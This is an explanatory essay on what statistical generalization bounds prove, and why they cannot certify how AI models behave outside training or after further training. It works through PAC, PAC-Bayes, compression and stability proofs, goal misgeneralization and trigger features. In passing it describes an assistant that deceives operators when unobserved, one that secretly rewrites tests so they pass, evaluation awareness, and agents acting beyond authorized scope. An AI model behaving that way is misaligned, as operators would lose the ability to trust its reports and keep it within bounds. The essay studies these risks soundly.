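# What generalization guarantees say about a model's behavior outside its training distribution

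## What do we want to know about a trained model's behavior?

In machine learning, generalization means a model's performance on examples it was not trained on. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies it, and its central theorems are called generalization bounds. They show that if new examples come from the same source as the training examples, a model's average error on the new examples will very probably be close to its average error on the training examples. But people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, want to know what a model will do in situations unlike its training, and what it will do after further training.

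### How training works

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. To train it, developers choose a loss, a formula that gives each output a number, with higher numbers for worse outputs. For a spam filter, the loss can be 1 for a message in the wrong folder and 0 for a message in the right one. An algorithm calculates which way to adjust each weight to lower the average loss on a batch of examples, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this with fresh batches, often for millions of steps. Developers choose the loss and the examples but do not write the resulting function themselves, and they currently cannot determine most of what it will do by inspecting its weights.

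A language model is usually trained in three stages. In pretraining, it processes a very large amount of text, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to each next word (strictly, each token, which is a word or piece of a word). After "The capital of France is", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9, about 0.1, while one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on conversations that demonstrate the desired behavior, such as one where an assistant politely declines to help break into an email account. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a scorer gives each a reward. For example, a program might get 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails them. The algorithm then makes highly rewarded answers more probable. A reward is in effect a loss with the sign reversed, so the same terms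 apply, but the data now includes the model's own outputs, which change as the model changes.

The spam filter's training distribution is the probability distribution that theorists assume its training examples come from, for example the mail that reaches one law firm in one year. Its deployment distribution is the distribution of situations in which it is used, perhaps a hospital's mail two years later. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, such as spammers switching from lottery prizes to fake invoices. The standard theorems assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every example is a separate draw from one fixed distribution.

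Expected loss is the loss averaged over a whole distribution rather than a finite sample. If the filter misfiles 3 messages in a sample of 1,000, its sample loss is 0.003, while its expected loss is the rate at which it would misfile messages in an endless supply of the same kind of mail. For a function $f$, a distribution $D$ and a loss $\ell$, the expected loss is $L_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(f(x),y)]$. The same function can have a different expected loss on each distribution, and it is not obvious what $D$ should be for a language model. Web text, model conversations and scored answers are three different distributions, and a theorem about one does not cover the other two.

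A disposition is what a model would do across a range of situations, including ones that have not occurred. If the filter would let through any message that mentions the firm's senior partner, it has that disposition even if no spammer ever finds out. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) calls this kind of behavioral tendency a "propensity" and distinguishes it from capability. A model may be able to explain how to develop a bioweapon and still have no tendency to do so.

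### Two statements about one assistant

Suppose a company is about to deploy an AI assistant, and consider two things that someone might assert about it.

- Statement A: its error on new prompts like the training prompts is below 1%.
- Statement B: it will not deceive its operators when it believes it is unobserved, now or after its next round of training.

The word "believes" need not be taken literally, since B can be read as a statement about inputs that contain signs that nobody is checking. A generalization bound could in principle support a statement like A, although the bounds for large networks may not be tight enough to do so. B is surprisingly different from A, and closer to what the company's operators would want to know.

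A limits only the average error rate. An assistant that answers a million prompts a day can satisfy A while making almost 10,000 errors a day, and those errors can be of any kind. B, however, is false if the assistant commits even one act of the kind that B rules out.

The error also depends on the choice of loss. A loss assigns a number to each output, and it can assign the same number to an honest output and a dishonest one. For example, a coding assistant that reports "all tests pass" may have repaired the program, or it may have rewritten the tests without saying so. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, the loss is identical in both cases. B is about the content of the behavior, so a low loss supports it only to the extent that the scorer detects deception.

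A also covers only prompts "like the training prompts", whereas B is about a condition that may be rare in training. In reinforcement learning, a scorer evaluates the outputs, so convincing evidence that nobody is looking could well be scarce. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use could behave well in tests and badly in ordinary use. OpenAI reports more signs of "evaluation awareness" (recognizing a test as a test) in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to documentation that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). This weakens the inference from good behavior in tests to good behavior elsewhere, though it isn't evidence of deception.

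More ordinary shifts matter too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that much alignment training consists of comparing two text answers to one short prompt, while a deployed agent reads long sequences of emails and files and acts through software tools. They cite experiments in which models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out when given tools, though they call the evidence preliminary.

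Finally, A describes one fixed set of weights. The next update produces a different function, and a theorem about the old one does not automatically apply to it. The company could draw a fresh sample and establish A again, but B is a claim made in advance about a model that does not exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute says in its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, that it knows of no prior work on how fast models lose safety constraints under repeated fine-tuning.

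Closing one of these gaps would leave the others open. For example, if the scorer never missed a lie, the loss would measure the right thing, but it would still be only an average, measured on the old distribution with the old weights.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A model can fail in a new situation by acting incompetently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization and contrasts it with goal misgeneralization, in which the model competently advances an unintended goal.

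The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021), which trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still getting past obstacles as skillfully as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the two goals could not be told apart by their reward.

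One may wonder whether "go right" is really the agent's goal, since "go to the tall wall at the end" would explain the same runs. The researchers concede the ambiguity and report further experiments that favor "go right". Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that sidesteps some of this. On their account a model misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new setting,

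- it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would make it perform the task well, and
- its untuned behavior does not fit the intended goal and does fit some other goal.

"Fit" here means only that we can view the behavior as performing that task well. The model doesn't need to represent a goal internally or have any desire to reach it.

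One of their examples shows why the distinction matters. An agent earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that visited them in that order. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing or moves at random would usually have scored 0 or 1 in this game, so competently following the wrong bot was the worse failure.

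The effect also occurs without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of exactly two unknowns before doing a sum. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?".

Greater competence does not reliably help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* discusses an agent that plans with an internal model of its environment and an internal estimate of reward. It notes that a better model of the environment would probably reduce breakdowns, but could make the goal failure worse if the reward estimate is biased, because the agent would plan more effectively toward the wrong goal.

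It is unclear how much we can conclude from such cases. Most are toy settings that researchers built so that two goals would call for different behavior (the sphere-visiting agent is an exception, since other researchers had trained it for other purposes). More varied training also often fixes the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In a grid game, Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and it kept collecting protective shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not.

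But the fix depended on varying the right feature. The CoinRun levels already had a new layout every time, and this didn't correct the goal the agent learned as long as the coin stayed in the same place. The experimenters knew to vary the coin's position because they had held it constant themselves. Nobody has a list of the features that happened to stay constant in a large language model's training.

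### Why the question is practical

Developers already hold models back over this kind of behavior. After a security incident involving its agents in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases on one test, against 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. But the newsletter Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra did act out of scope in a different test, by the UK AI Security Institute. The 0% rate on one test therefore did not guarantee the same behavior on another test or in the next version.

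### The argument in premises

The case that generalization bounds cannot settle statements like B runs as follows.

1. A generalization bound limits the expected loss of a fixed model on the distribution that supplied its training examples.
2. Many functions fit that distribution equally well and behave differently on inputs that it makes very rare or impossible.
3. A small expected loss leaves room for grave failures on rare inputs, and an adversary, or the model itself, may single those inputs out.
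4. Deployment differs from training, and theorems that carry a guarantee across the difference need assumptions about the shift that developers cannot at present verify for language models.
5. Further training changes the function, and a low loss before the update does not determine the behavior after it.
6. What operators need to know concerns particular acts, in situations unlike training, including after further training.

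Operators cannot establish what they need to know from a generalization bound alone, however tight it is. They would also need to know which function training selects among those that fit the training data, and how later updates change that function.

Premise 2 is easy to prove mathematically, but the existence of badly behaved functions that fit the data is no reason for worry if training practically never selects them. Much therefore depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training process select one function among the many that fit. Someone who expects this bias to favor the intended behavior can accept all six premises and still be fairly unconcerned about deployment.

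Premise 4 is the most vulnerable to new results, because a theorem whose assumptions developers could check would weaken it. One can also accept that bounds are not enough but argue that nobody needs a theory to replace them, because testing, monitoring and retesting after every update are sufficient. This position is respectable, and its strength depends on how often behavior in tests carries over to situations nobody thought to test.

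## What do PAC, compression and stability bounds prove?

The classical generalization bounds measure different things, but each has a short proof containing one step that fails if the new examples come from a different distribution than the training examples. This section goes through the proofs to find that step, because it matters more for alignment than the final formula.

The basic framework, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, goes back to Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). "Approximately" refers to the gap a theorem allows between a model's loss on the sample and its expected loss. "Probably" refers to δ, the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the actual gap is larger.

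### From one function to many

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the training sample $S$ consists of $n$ i.i.d. examples from $D$. Let $\hat L_S(f)$ be the average loss of $f$ on $S$.

Pick one function $f$ before looking at the data. Its losses on the $n$ examples are then independent numbers between 0 and 1, and because every example comes from $D$, each of them has mean $L_D(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

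$$\Pr\left[L_D(f) - \hat L_S(f) \ge t\right] \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples, for instance, the probability that the expected loss exceeds the sample loss by 0.02 or more is at most $e^{-8}$, about 0.0003.

The words "has mean $L_D(f)$" depend on the same-distribution assumption. If we cared about some other distribution $D'$, the sample average would still approach $L_D(f)$ as $n$ grew, and the inequality would give no information about $L_{D'}(f)$.

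A training algorithm, however, picks its function after looking at the data. It picks one that did well on the sample, and some functions do well by luck. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, any particular person has about a 0.1% chance of getting ten heads, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of them will. If someone does, it would be a mistake to conclude that she is good at tossing heads.

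The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if the hypothesis class $H$ is finite, the probability that any function in it has a gap of $t$ or more is at most $|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for $t$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $H$ satisfies

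$$L_D(f) \le \hat L_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Since this holds for all the functions at once, it holds for whichever one the algorithm outputs.

Consider a model that fits in a file of $10^6$ bits. There are at most $2^{10^6}$ such files, so $\ln|H|$ is at most $10^6 \times \ln 2$, about 693,147. With $n = 10^8$ examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{693{,}147 + 4.6}{2 \times 10^8}} \approx 0.059.$$

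A model with a sample loss of 0.03 would therefore have an expected loss of at most 0.089, with 99% confidence. Raising the confidence barely changes this bound, since lowering δ to one in a billion adds only about 16 to the numerator. File size has a much larger effect. For a file of $10^9$ bits, the same formula gives a gap of 1.86, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each would need about $10^{13}$ independent examples to bring the gap back to 0.059.

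Treating all functions equally can make the bound looser than necessary. We can instead assign each function $f$ in the class a prior probability $P(f)$ before seeing the data, and give it a share $P(f)\delta$ of the allowed failure probability. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2023) gives the short proof. It chooses a separate $t$ for each function so that $e^{-2nt^2} = P(f)\delta$, and the failure probabilities then add up to at most $\delta$. The result is the same formula with $\ln(1/P(f))$ in place of $\ln|H|$. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces this version to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s and notes that a uniform prior gives the textbook bound.

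If the prior favors short descriptions, a function that compresses to $C$ bits adds roughly $C$ bits to the bound's complexity term, however large the function class is. The bound still holds if the prior is poorly chosen, but it is looser.

### VC dimension and PAC-Bayes

Many classes are infinite, such as the set of all straight lines that divide a plane into two sides. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces $\ln|H|$ for these. It is the largest number $d$ of points that the class can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. Lines can do this for three points in a triangle but for no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis Dimension*, showed that a class is learnable in Valiant's sense exactly when $d$ is finite. Up to a constant factor in the last term, the bound is

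$$L_D(f) \le \hat L_S(f) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d \ln n}{n}}\right).$$

The proof introduces a hypothetical second sample of $n$ examples from $D$. If some function's expected loss is well above its loss on the first sample, its loss on the second is probably well above its loss on the first too. Now only the labels of these $2n$ points matter, and a class of VC dimension $d$ can label them in at most $(2en/d)^d$ ways, so a union bound is possible again. Each example in the first sample is then swapped with a partner in the second with probability 1/2. Because both examples came from $D$, swapping them leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a large difference in loss between the two samples could only be due to chance. This step requires a single distribution. If the second sample came from $D'$, the losses could also differ because the distributions do.

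McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) bounds the average loss of a random function drawn from a distribution $Q$, which may depend on the data. The prior $P$ may not. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[L_D(f)] \le \mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[\hat L_S(f)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under $Q$ of $\ln(Q(f)/P(f))$. It is zero if training leaves $Q$ equal to the prior $P$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one function $f$ from a discrete class, the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(f))$, which gives nearly the same bound as the earlier one with a prior.

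The proof uses the inequality $\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\varphi}]$, with $\varphi(f)$ set to about $2n$ times the squared gap. The last term averages over the prior $P$, which doesn't depend on the data, so we can treat each function as fixed and apply a Hoeffding-type inequality to it. As before, this works only because the sample loss of a fixed function has mean $L_D(f)$.

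### Compression and stability

Littlestone and Warmuth proposed a different approach in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability* (1986). Suppose that an algorithm's output depends on only $k$ of its $n$ training examples, so that anyone who had those $k$ could reconstruct the whole function. A support vector machine is like this, since only the examples nearest to the boundary between two classes determine where the boundary goes. The other $n-k$ examples played no part in building the function and can serve as a fresh test. There are at most $n^k$ ways to choose the $k$ examples, and a union bound over them gives

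$$L_D(f) \le \hat L_{\text{rest}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{k\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{2(n-k)}},$$

where $\hat L_{\text{rest}}$ is the average loss on the unused examples. For $k = 50$, $n = 100{,}000$ and δ = 0.01, the gap is about 0.054. The proof needs the same-distribution assumption when it treats the unused examples as a fresh test, because they test the function only on the distribution they came from.

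Arora, Ge and colleagues compress the network rather than the data in *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (2018). Trained networks often tolerate a good deal of rounding and noise. If a network $f$ has a near-copy $g$ with $q$ adjustable numbers, each taking one of $r$ values, there are at most $r^q$ possible copies, and the finite-class argument gives

$$L_D(g) \le \hat L_{\gamma}(f) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{q \ln r}{n}}\right).$$

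The term $\hat L_{\gamma}$ counts a training example as an error unless the network's score for the right answer beats every other score by a margin γ. The guarantee covers the copy $g$, not the original network. Like the finite-class bound, it relies on a single distribution in the step where Hoeffding's inequality compares the sample average with $L_D$.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, avoid counting functions altogether. Call an algorithm uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one training example never changes the resulting function's loss, on any input, by more than β. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

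$$L_D(f) \le \hat L_S(f) + \beta + (2n\beta + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

(Their own theorem is about removing a training example rather than replacing it, and its constants are slightly different.) If β shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The proof first bounds the average gap, over all possible samples, between the loss on a new example and the loss on a training example. Swapping the two examples in the training loss leaves its average unchanged, because both came from $D$. The two losses are now those of two models on the same example, and the models' training sets differ in only one example, so the losses differ by at most β. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that the gap on a particular sample rarely exceeds this average by much. The swap would be invalid if the new example came from a different distribution.

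*Train Faster, Generalize Better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) shows that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is stable in this sense when training is short and the loss is smooth and convex (shaped like a bowl). Under those conditions on the loss, $\beta \le \frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_t \alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the size of step $t$ and $G$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. The proof compares two runs whose data differ in one example. Steps on shared examples do not push the two sets of weights apart. The differing example comes up with probability $1/n$ at each step and separates them by at most $2\alpha_t G$. But the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and the paper's result for that case is weaker and requires the steps to shrink over time.

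### The complaint that bounds are loose

Two common objections to these theorems are often confused. One is that the bounds are loose, so the true expected loss may be far below the bound. The other is that $L_D(f)$ is the wrong quantity for some purposes, however accurately we know it. Most of the published debate is about looseness.

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) made the problem prominent by showing that standard image networks can fit a training set with random labels, even though the same networks predict well when trained on the true ones. With ten equally common classes, a network that has memorized random labels has a sample error of 0 and an expected error of 90%. A bound whose gap depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples gives the same gap for both networks, so it has to allow a gap of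 90 percentage points even for the network trained on true labels. This problem affects VC bounds and bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels.

A uniform convergence bound can be uninformative even when it covers only the functions that training tends to produce. *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives an example of a linear classifier with a small expected error. For nearly every training set, there is another, equally typical sample that the trained classifier gets almost entirely wrong. A bound that holds for all typical samples and all of these functions at once must therefore allow a gap close to 1 between sample error and expected error.

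The most general result, proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024), is that no bound can be uniformly tight for an overparameterized model if the bound depends only on the training set and the learned function. The paper calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true expected loss for every learning algorithm and every distribution. A model is overparameterized, roughly, if it has far more parameters than training examples. Jiang and colleagues had earlier tested more than a dozen published bounds and found none that was uniformly tight.

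The core of their argument starts with $d$ equally likely points that the class can label in every possible way, and a training sample of $n \le d/2$ examples, so at least half the points remain unseen. The learned function fits the sample perfectly. It may also match the true labels everywhere else, in which case its expected error is 0. Or the true labels of the unseen points may be unrelated to it, in which case it gets about half of them wrong and its expected error is at least about $(d-n)/2d$. The sample and the function are the same in both cases, so a formula that estimates the error from them alone gives the same value in both. In at least one case, that value must be off by at least about $(d-n)/4d$, which is 1/8 when $n = d/2$.

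Tight bounds may still exist for particular algorithms on particular distributions, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for those. (They also prove that if an algorithm learns certain rich classes well, no bound for it can be tight on every distribution, even if the bound can use the algorithm.) They concede that it is debatable which published bounds their theorem covers.

Anyone who only wants to know $L_D(f)$ can avoid the problem by setting some examples aside before training and testing the model on them. The bound then covers a single function, chosen without looking at the test data, so $\ln|H|$ is 0. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.015. Gastpar and colleagues object that such a test is only a measurement and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes. That seems right, but it also means that looseness is mostly a problem for explaining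 generalization, and much less of a problem for certifying a model on the training distribution.

### Wilson's defense of the classical theory

Some theorists think the classical theory still works as an explanation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalization, because bounds that use a prior already account for it. These bounds require only that the function found by training has a low sample loss and a short description, however large the class it came from.

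His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that increases with the order of each term. It can fit pure noise perfectly, as the image networks could. But when the data have a simple structure, the polynomial uses mostly low-order terms and predicts new points reasonably well. So the ability to fit noise isn't unique to neural networks, and it doesn't prevent a model from generalizing.

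Zhang and colleagues had proposed that any purported measure of generalization should differ between natural and randomized data. Wilson replies that description length passes this test, and a quick calculation supports him. A function that reproduces $n$ random labels from ten classes must contain about $n \ln 10$ of information in the formula's units, and $\sqrt{n\ln 10/(2n)}$ is about 1.07. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous for a network that has memorized random labels, whatever the sample size. A network that has found a compact rule can get a much smaller bound. Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters for which the bound limits the error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, to 16.6% with at least 95% probability.

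This is consistent with the impossibility theorem. A bound based on description length is informative for functions that compress but loose for correct functions that don't, so it isn't uniformly tight, and Wilson's argument doesn't depend on uniform tightness.

I find his case persuasive

 as far as looseness goes. It is less complete as an explanation, because the bound takes the size of the compressed model as an input, which one measures after training. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks seem to prefer compressible solutions.

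### Bounds for language models

Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in 2023. Before then, a skeptic could say that these methods worked only for small image classifiers. They treated whole documents as the i.i.d. examples, since the words within a document depend on one another. The usual next-token loss has no maximum, so they capped it by mixing a little of the uniform distribution over the vocabulary into each prediction.

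A version of GPT-2 was trained with only a small set of numbers allowed to vary, so that it would have a short description. The bound on its loss was 12.12 bits per token, better than the 15.62 of random guessing, while the bound for the ordinary, uncompressed model was a vacuous 70.76. But the compressed model performed worse on new text, with a loss of 10.53 bits per token compared with 4.35 for the ordinary one, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

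Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained much tighter bounds by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. Tokens are not independent, so they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each term to depend on the earlier ones. With a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, rounding the weights of Meta's LLaMA2 models to 2 bits each was enough compression to get these bounds. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of internal features a model uses, about ten thousand, instead of by its parameters.

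| Source | Model | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 small, compressed | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.41% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-7B, 2-bit | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.50% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-70B, 2-bit | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.26% |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | GPT-2 small | 14.84 | 15.62 | – |
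| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | Gemma-2B | 13.60 | 17.97 | – |

Top-1 error is the share of tokens that the model's most probable guess gets wrong. The finite-class formula roughly reproduces the LLaMA2 pattern. Seven billion weights at 2 bits each take $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ bits, which gives a gap of about 0.06 for 1.2 trillion tokens, and seventy billion weights give about 0.20. The larger model fits the text better, but its bound is worse because its description is ten times as long. This qualifies Wilson's remark that bounds often improve as models grow. The feature-based bounds are sensitive to the number of calibration tokens. With 32,000 instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

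What happens if the data grows along with the model? Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, consider models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Their bound on the gap is

$$C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{(loss from rounding)},$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and $C$ is approximately the number of parameters per token times the bits per parameter times $\ln 2$. In their worked estimate, with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the four terms are about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10. The total is 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), on top of a training loss of around 2. Random guessing would cost about 11.

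Finzi and colleagues argue that the gap shrinks with scale, because the loss varies less in larger models and rounding harms them less. In this estimate, however, those effects reduce only the two small terms. The two large terms shrink only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter, which Finzi and colleagues argue separately, using information theory.

Researchers are extending the method to other ways of adapting a model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives bounds for choosing a prompt by its performance on examples. There are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so with 1,000 examples and a uniform prior, the bound on the gap would be about 0.74. The paper uses more informative priors to reduce it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the method to training in which a program can check the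 answers.

The token-level bounds limit the expected loss on next tokens redrawn after the same contexts that occurred in the sample, "but not on data with contexts that are different", as Lotfi and colleagues put it. They argue that a model cannot do well by memorizing, because most contexts allow many continuations. They also report that an estimate of the bounded quantity has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. This correlation is weaker support than the figure suggests, since nearly everything about those models improves with size.

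### What an exact bound would leave open

Suppose that all these difficulties disappeared, and a theorem gave the exact expected loss of a trained model. For a deployment distribution $D'$, we can split the loss that matters into three parts:

$$L_{D'}(f) = \hat L_S(f) + \left[L_D(f) - \hat L_S(f)\right] + \left[L_{D'}(f) - L_D(f)\right].$$

Every bound above limits the first bracket. More data, better compression or a tighter proof can lower that limit to zero, but they don't affect the second bracket, which depends on how $f$ behaves where $D'$ and $D$ differ. Two functions that differ only on inputs that never occur under $D$ have the same $L_D$, so even an exact bound gives the same number for both.

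An exact bound would have shown that the CoinRun agent succeeds in levels like its training levels, but not how it would behave once the coin was moved.

The researchers who produce the tightest bounds do not claim that they apply outside the training distribution. Lotfi and colleagues list generalization beyond that distribution as a topic for future work and caution that bounds may not capture features of language models such as bias. Wilson mentions non-vacuous bounds for a network on problems other than the one it was first trained on, but computing such a bound still requires the network's loss on a sample from the new problem.

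The LLaMA2 bounds work the same way. They concern the distribution that supplied the evaluation text, so they are valid even though nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text the models were trained on. A developer can therefore get a guarantee for a new distribution by collecting examples from it. For an assistant that might behave differently when it appears to be unobserved, the developer would need a fair sample of those situations before they occur.

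## How can models with equal loss behave differently elsewhere?

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. As we saw with exact bounds, two functions that agree on the support of the training distribution have the same expected loss. The proof takes one line. Suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many inputs $x$, each with one correct output $y_x$. Then

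$$L_D(f) - L_D(g) = \sum_x D(x)\left[\ell(f(x),y_x) - \ell(g(x),y_x)\right].$$

Every term is zero, because $f(x) = g(x)$ on the support and $D(x) = 0$ everywhere else.

The two functions also have the same loss on every sample from $D$, since a sample contains only inputs from the support. So neither more training data nor a held-out test set from $D$ can distinguish them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, because the distribution and the loss do not determine a single function. If the functions instead disagree only on inputs with total probability $p$, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, their expected losses differ by at most $p$.

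### A feature that never varies in training

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, where the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo. Let $x_1$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $x_2$ be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The developers want the network to compute $x_1$. An alternative is $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1.

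| Animal ($x_1$) | Pixel ($x_2$) | Target: $x_1$ | Rival: $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cat) | 0 (red) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 (dog) | 0 (red) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 (cat) | 1 (yellow) | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 (dog) | 1 (yellow) | 1 | 0 | no |

The rival model makes no errors in training but is wrong on every photo with a yellow pixel. If a tenth of the photos in deployment have one, its error rate is 10%, and if all of them do, it is 100%, which is worse than guessing. The pixel is a trigger feature, meaning an input feature that is constant in training, varies in deployment and changes the model's behavior. For an AI assistant, the trigger feature could be any sign that nobody is checking its work.

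Nobody seriously expects an image classifier to fail like this, as Aaronson and colleagues point out themselves. Their complaint is that the classical theorems can't explain why it doesn't. (They go on to prove guarantees for functions that depend on few features.)

### The cost of a trigger in bits

Bounds based on compression are looser for the rival than for the target because the rival is more complicated, but the difference is tiny. Suppose that the trigger adds 20 bits to the model's description, about what it takes to pick out one feature from a million. For a model of $10^6$ bits and $10^8$ training examples, the finite-class bound allowed a gap of about 0.059. Twenty more bits add $20 \ln 2$, about 14, to a numerator of about 693,152, which raises the bound by about $6 \times 10^{-7}$. To raise it by even 0.01, the rival would need about 370,000 extra bits, more than a third of the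 size of the whole model.

The reply would still fail if the trigger were more complex. Both functions have an expected loss of exactly zero on the training distribution, so the rival's higher bound doesn't reflect a higher expected loss. It is just a looser limit on the error rate for photos with red pixels.

Training may tend to find the shorter of two functions that fit equally well, as a defender of the reply could argue. The bound doesn't establish this, because it would hold even if training always found the longer one.

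### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1946, and it became known as the new riddle of induction. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* explains, the evidence then seems to confirm "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two hypotheses predict different colors for an emerald first examined in 2030 or later, and we could invent infinitely many more predicates like "grue".

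In the terms of the cat and dog example, the date is the trigger feature and "grue" is the XOR.

Goodman argued that whether a color word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a language treats as basic. He introduced "bleen", which swaps blue and green in the definition of "grue". Someone whose language had "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". The date would make "green" seem artificial to them, just as it makes "grue" seem artificial to us.

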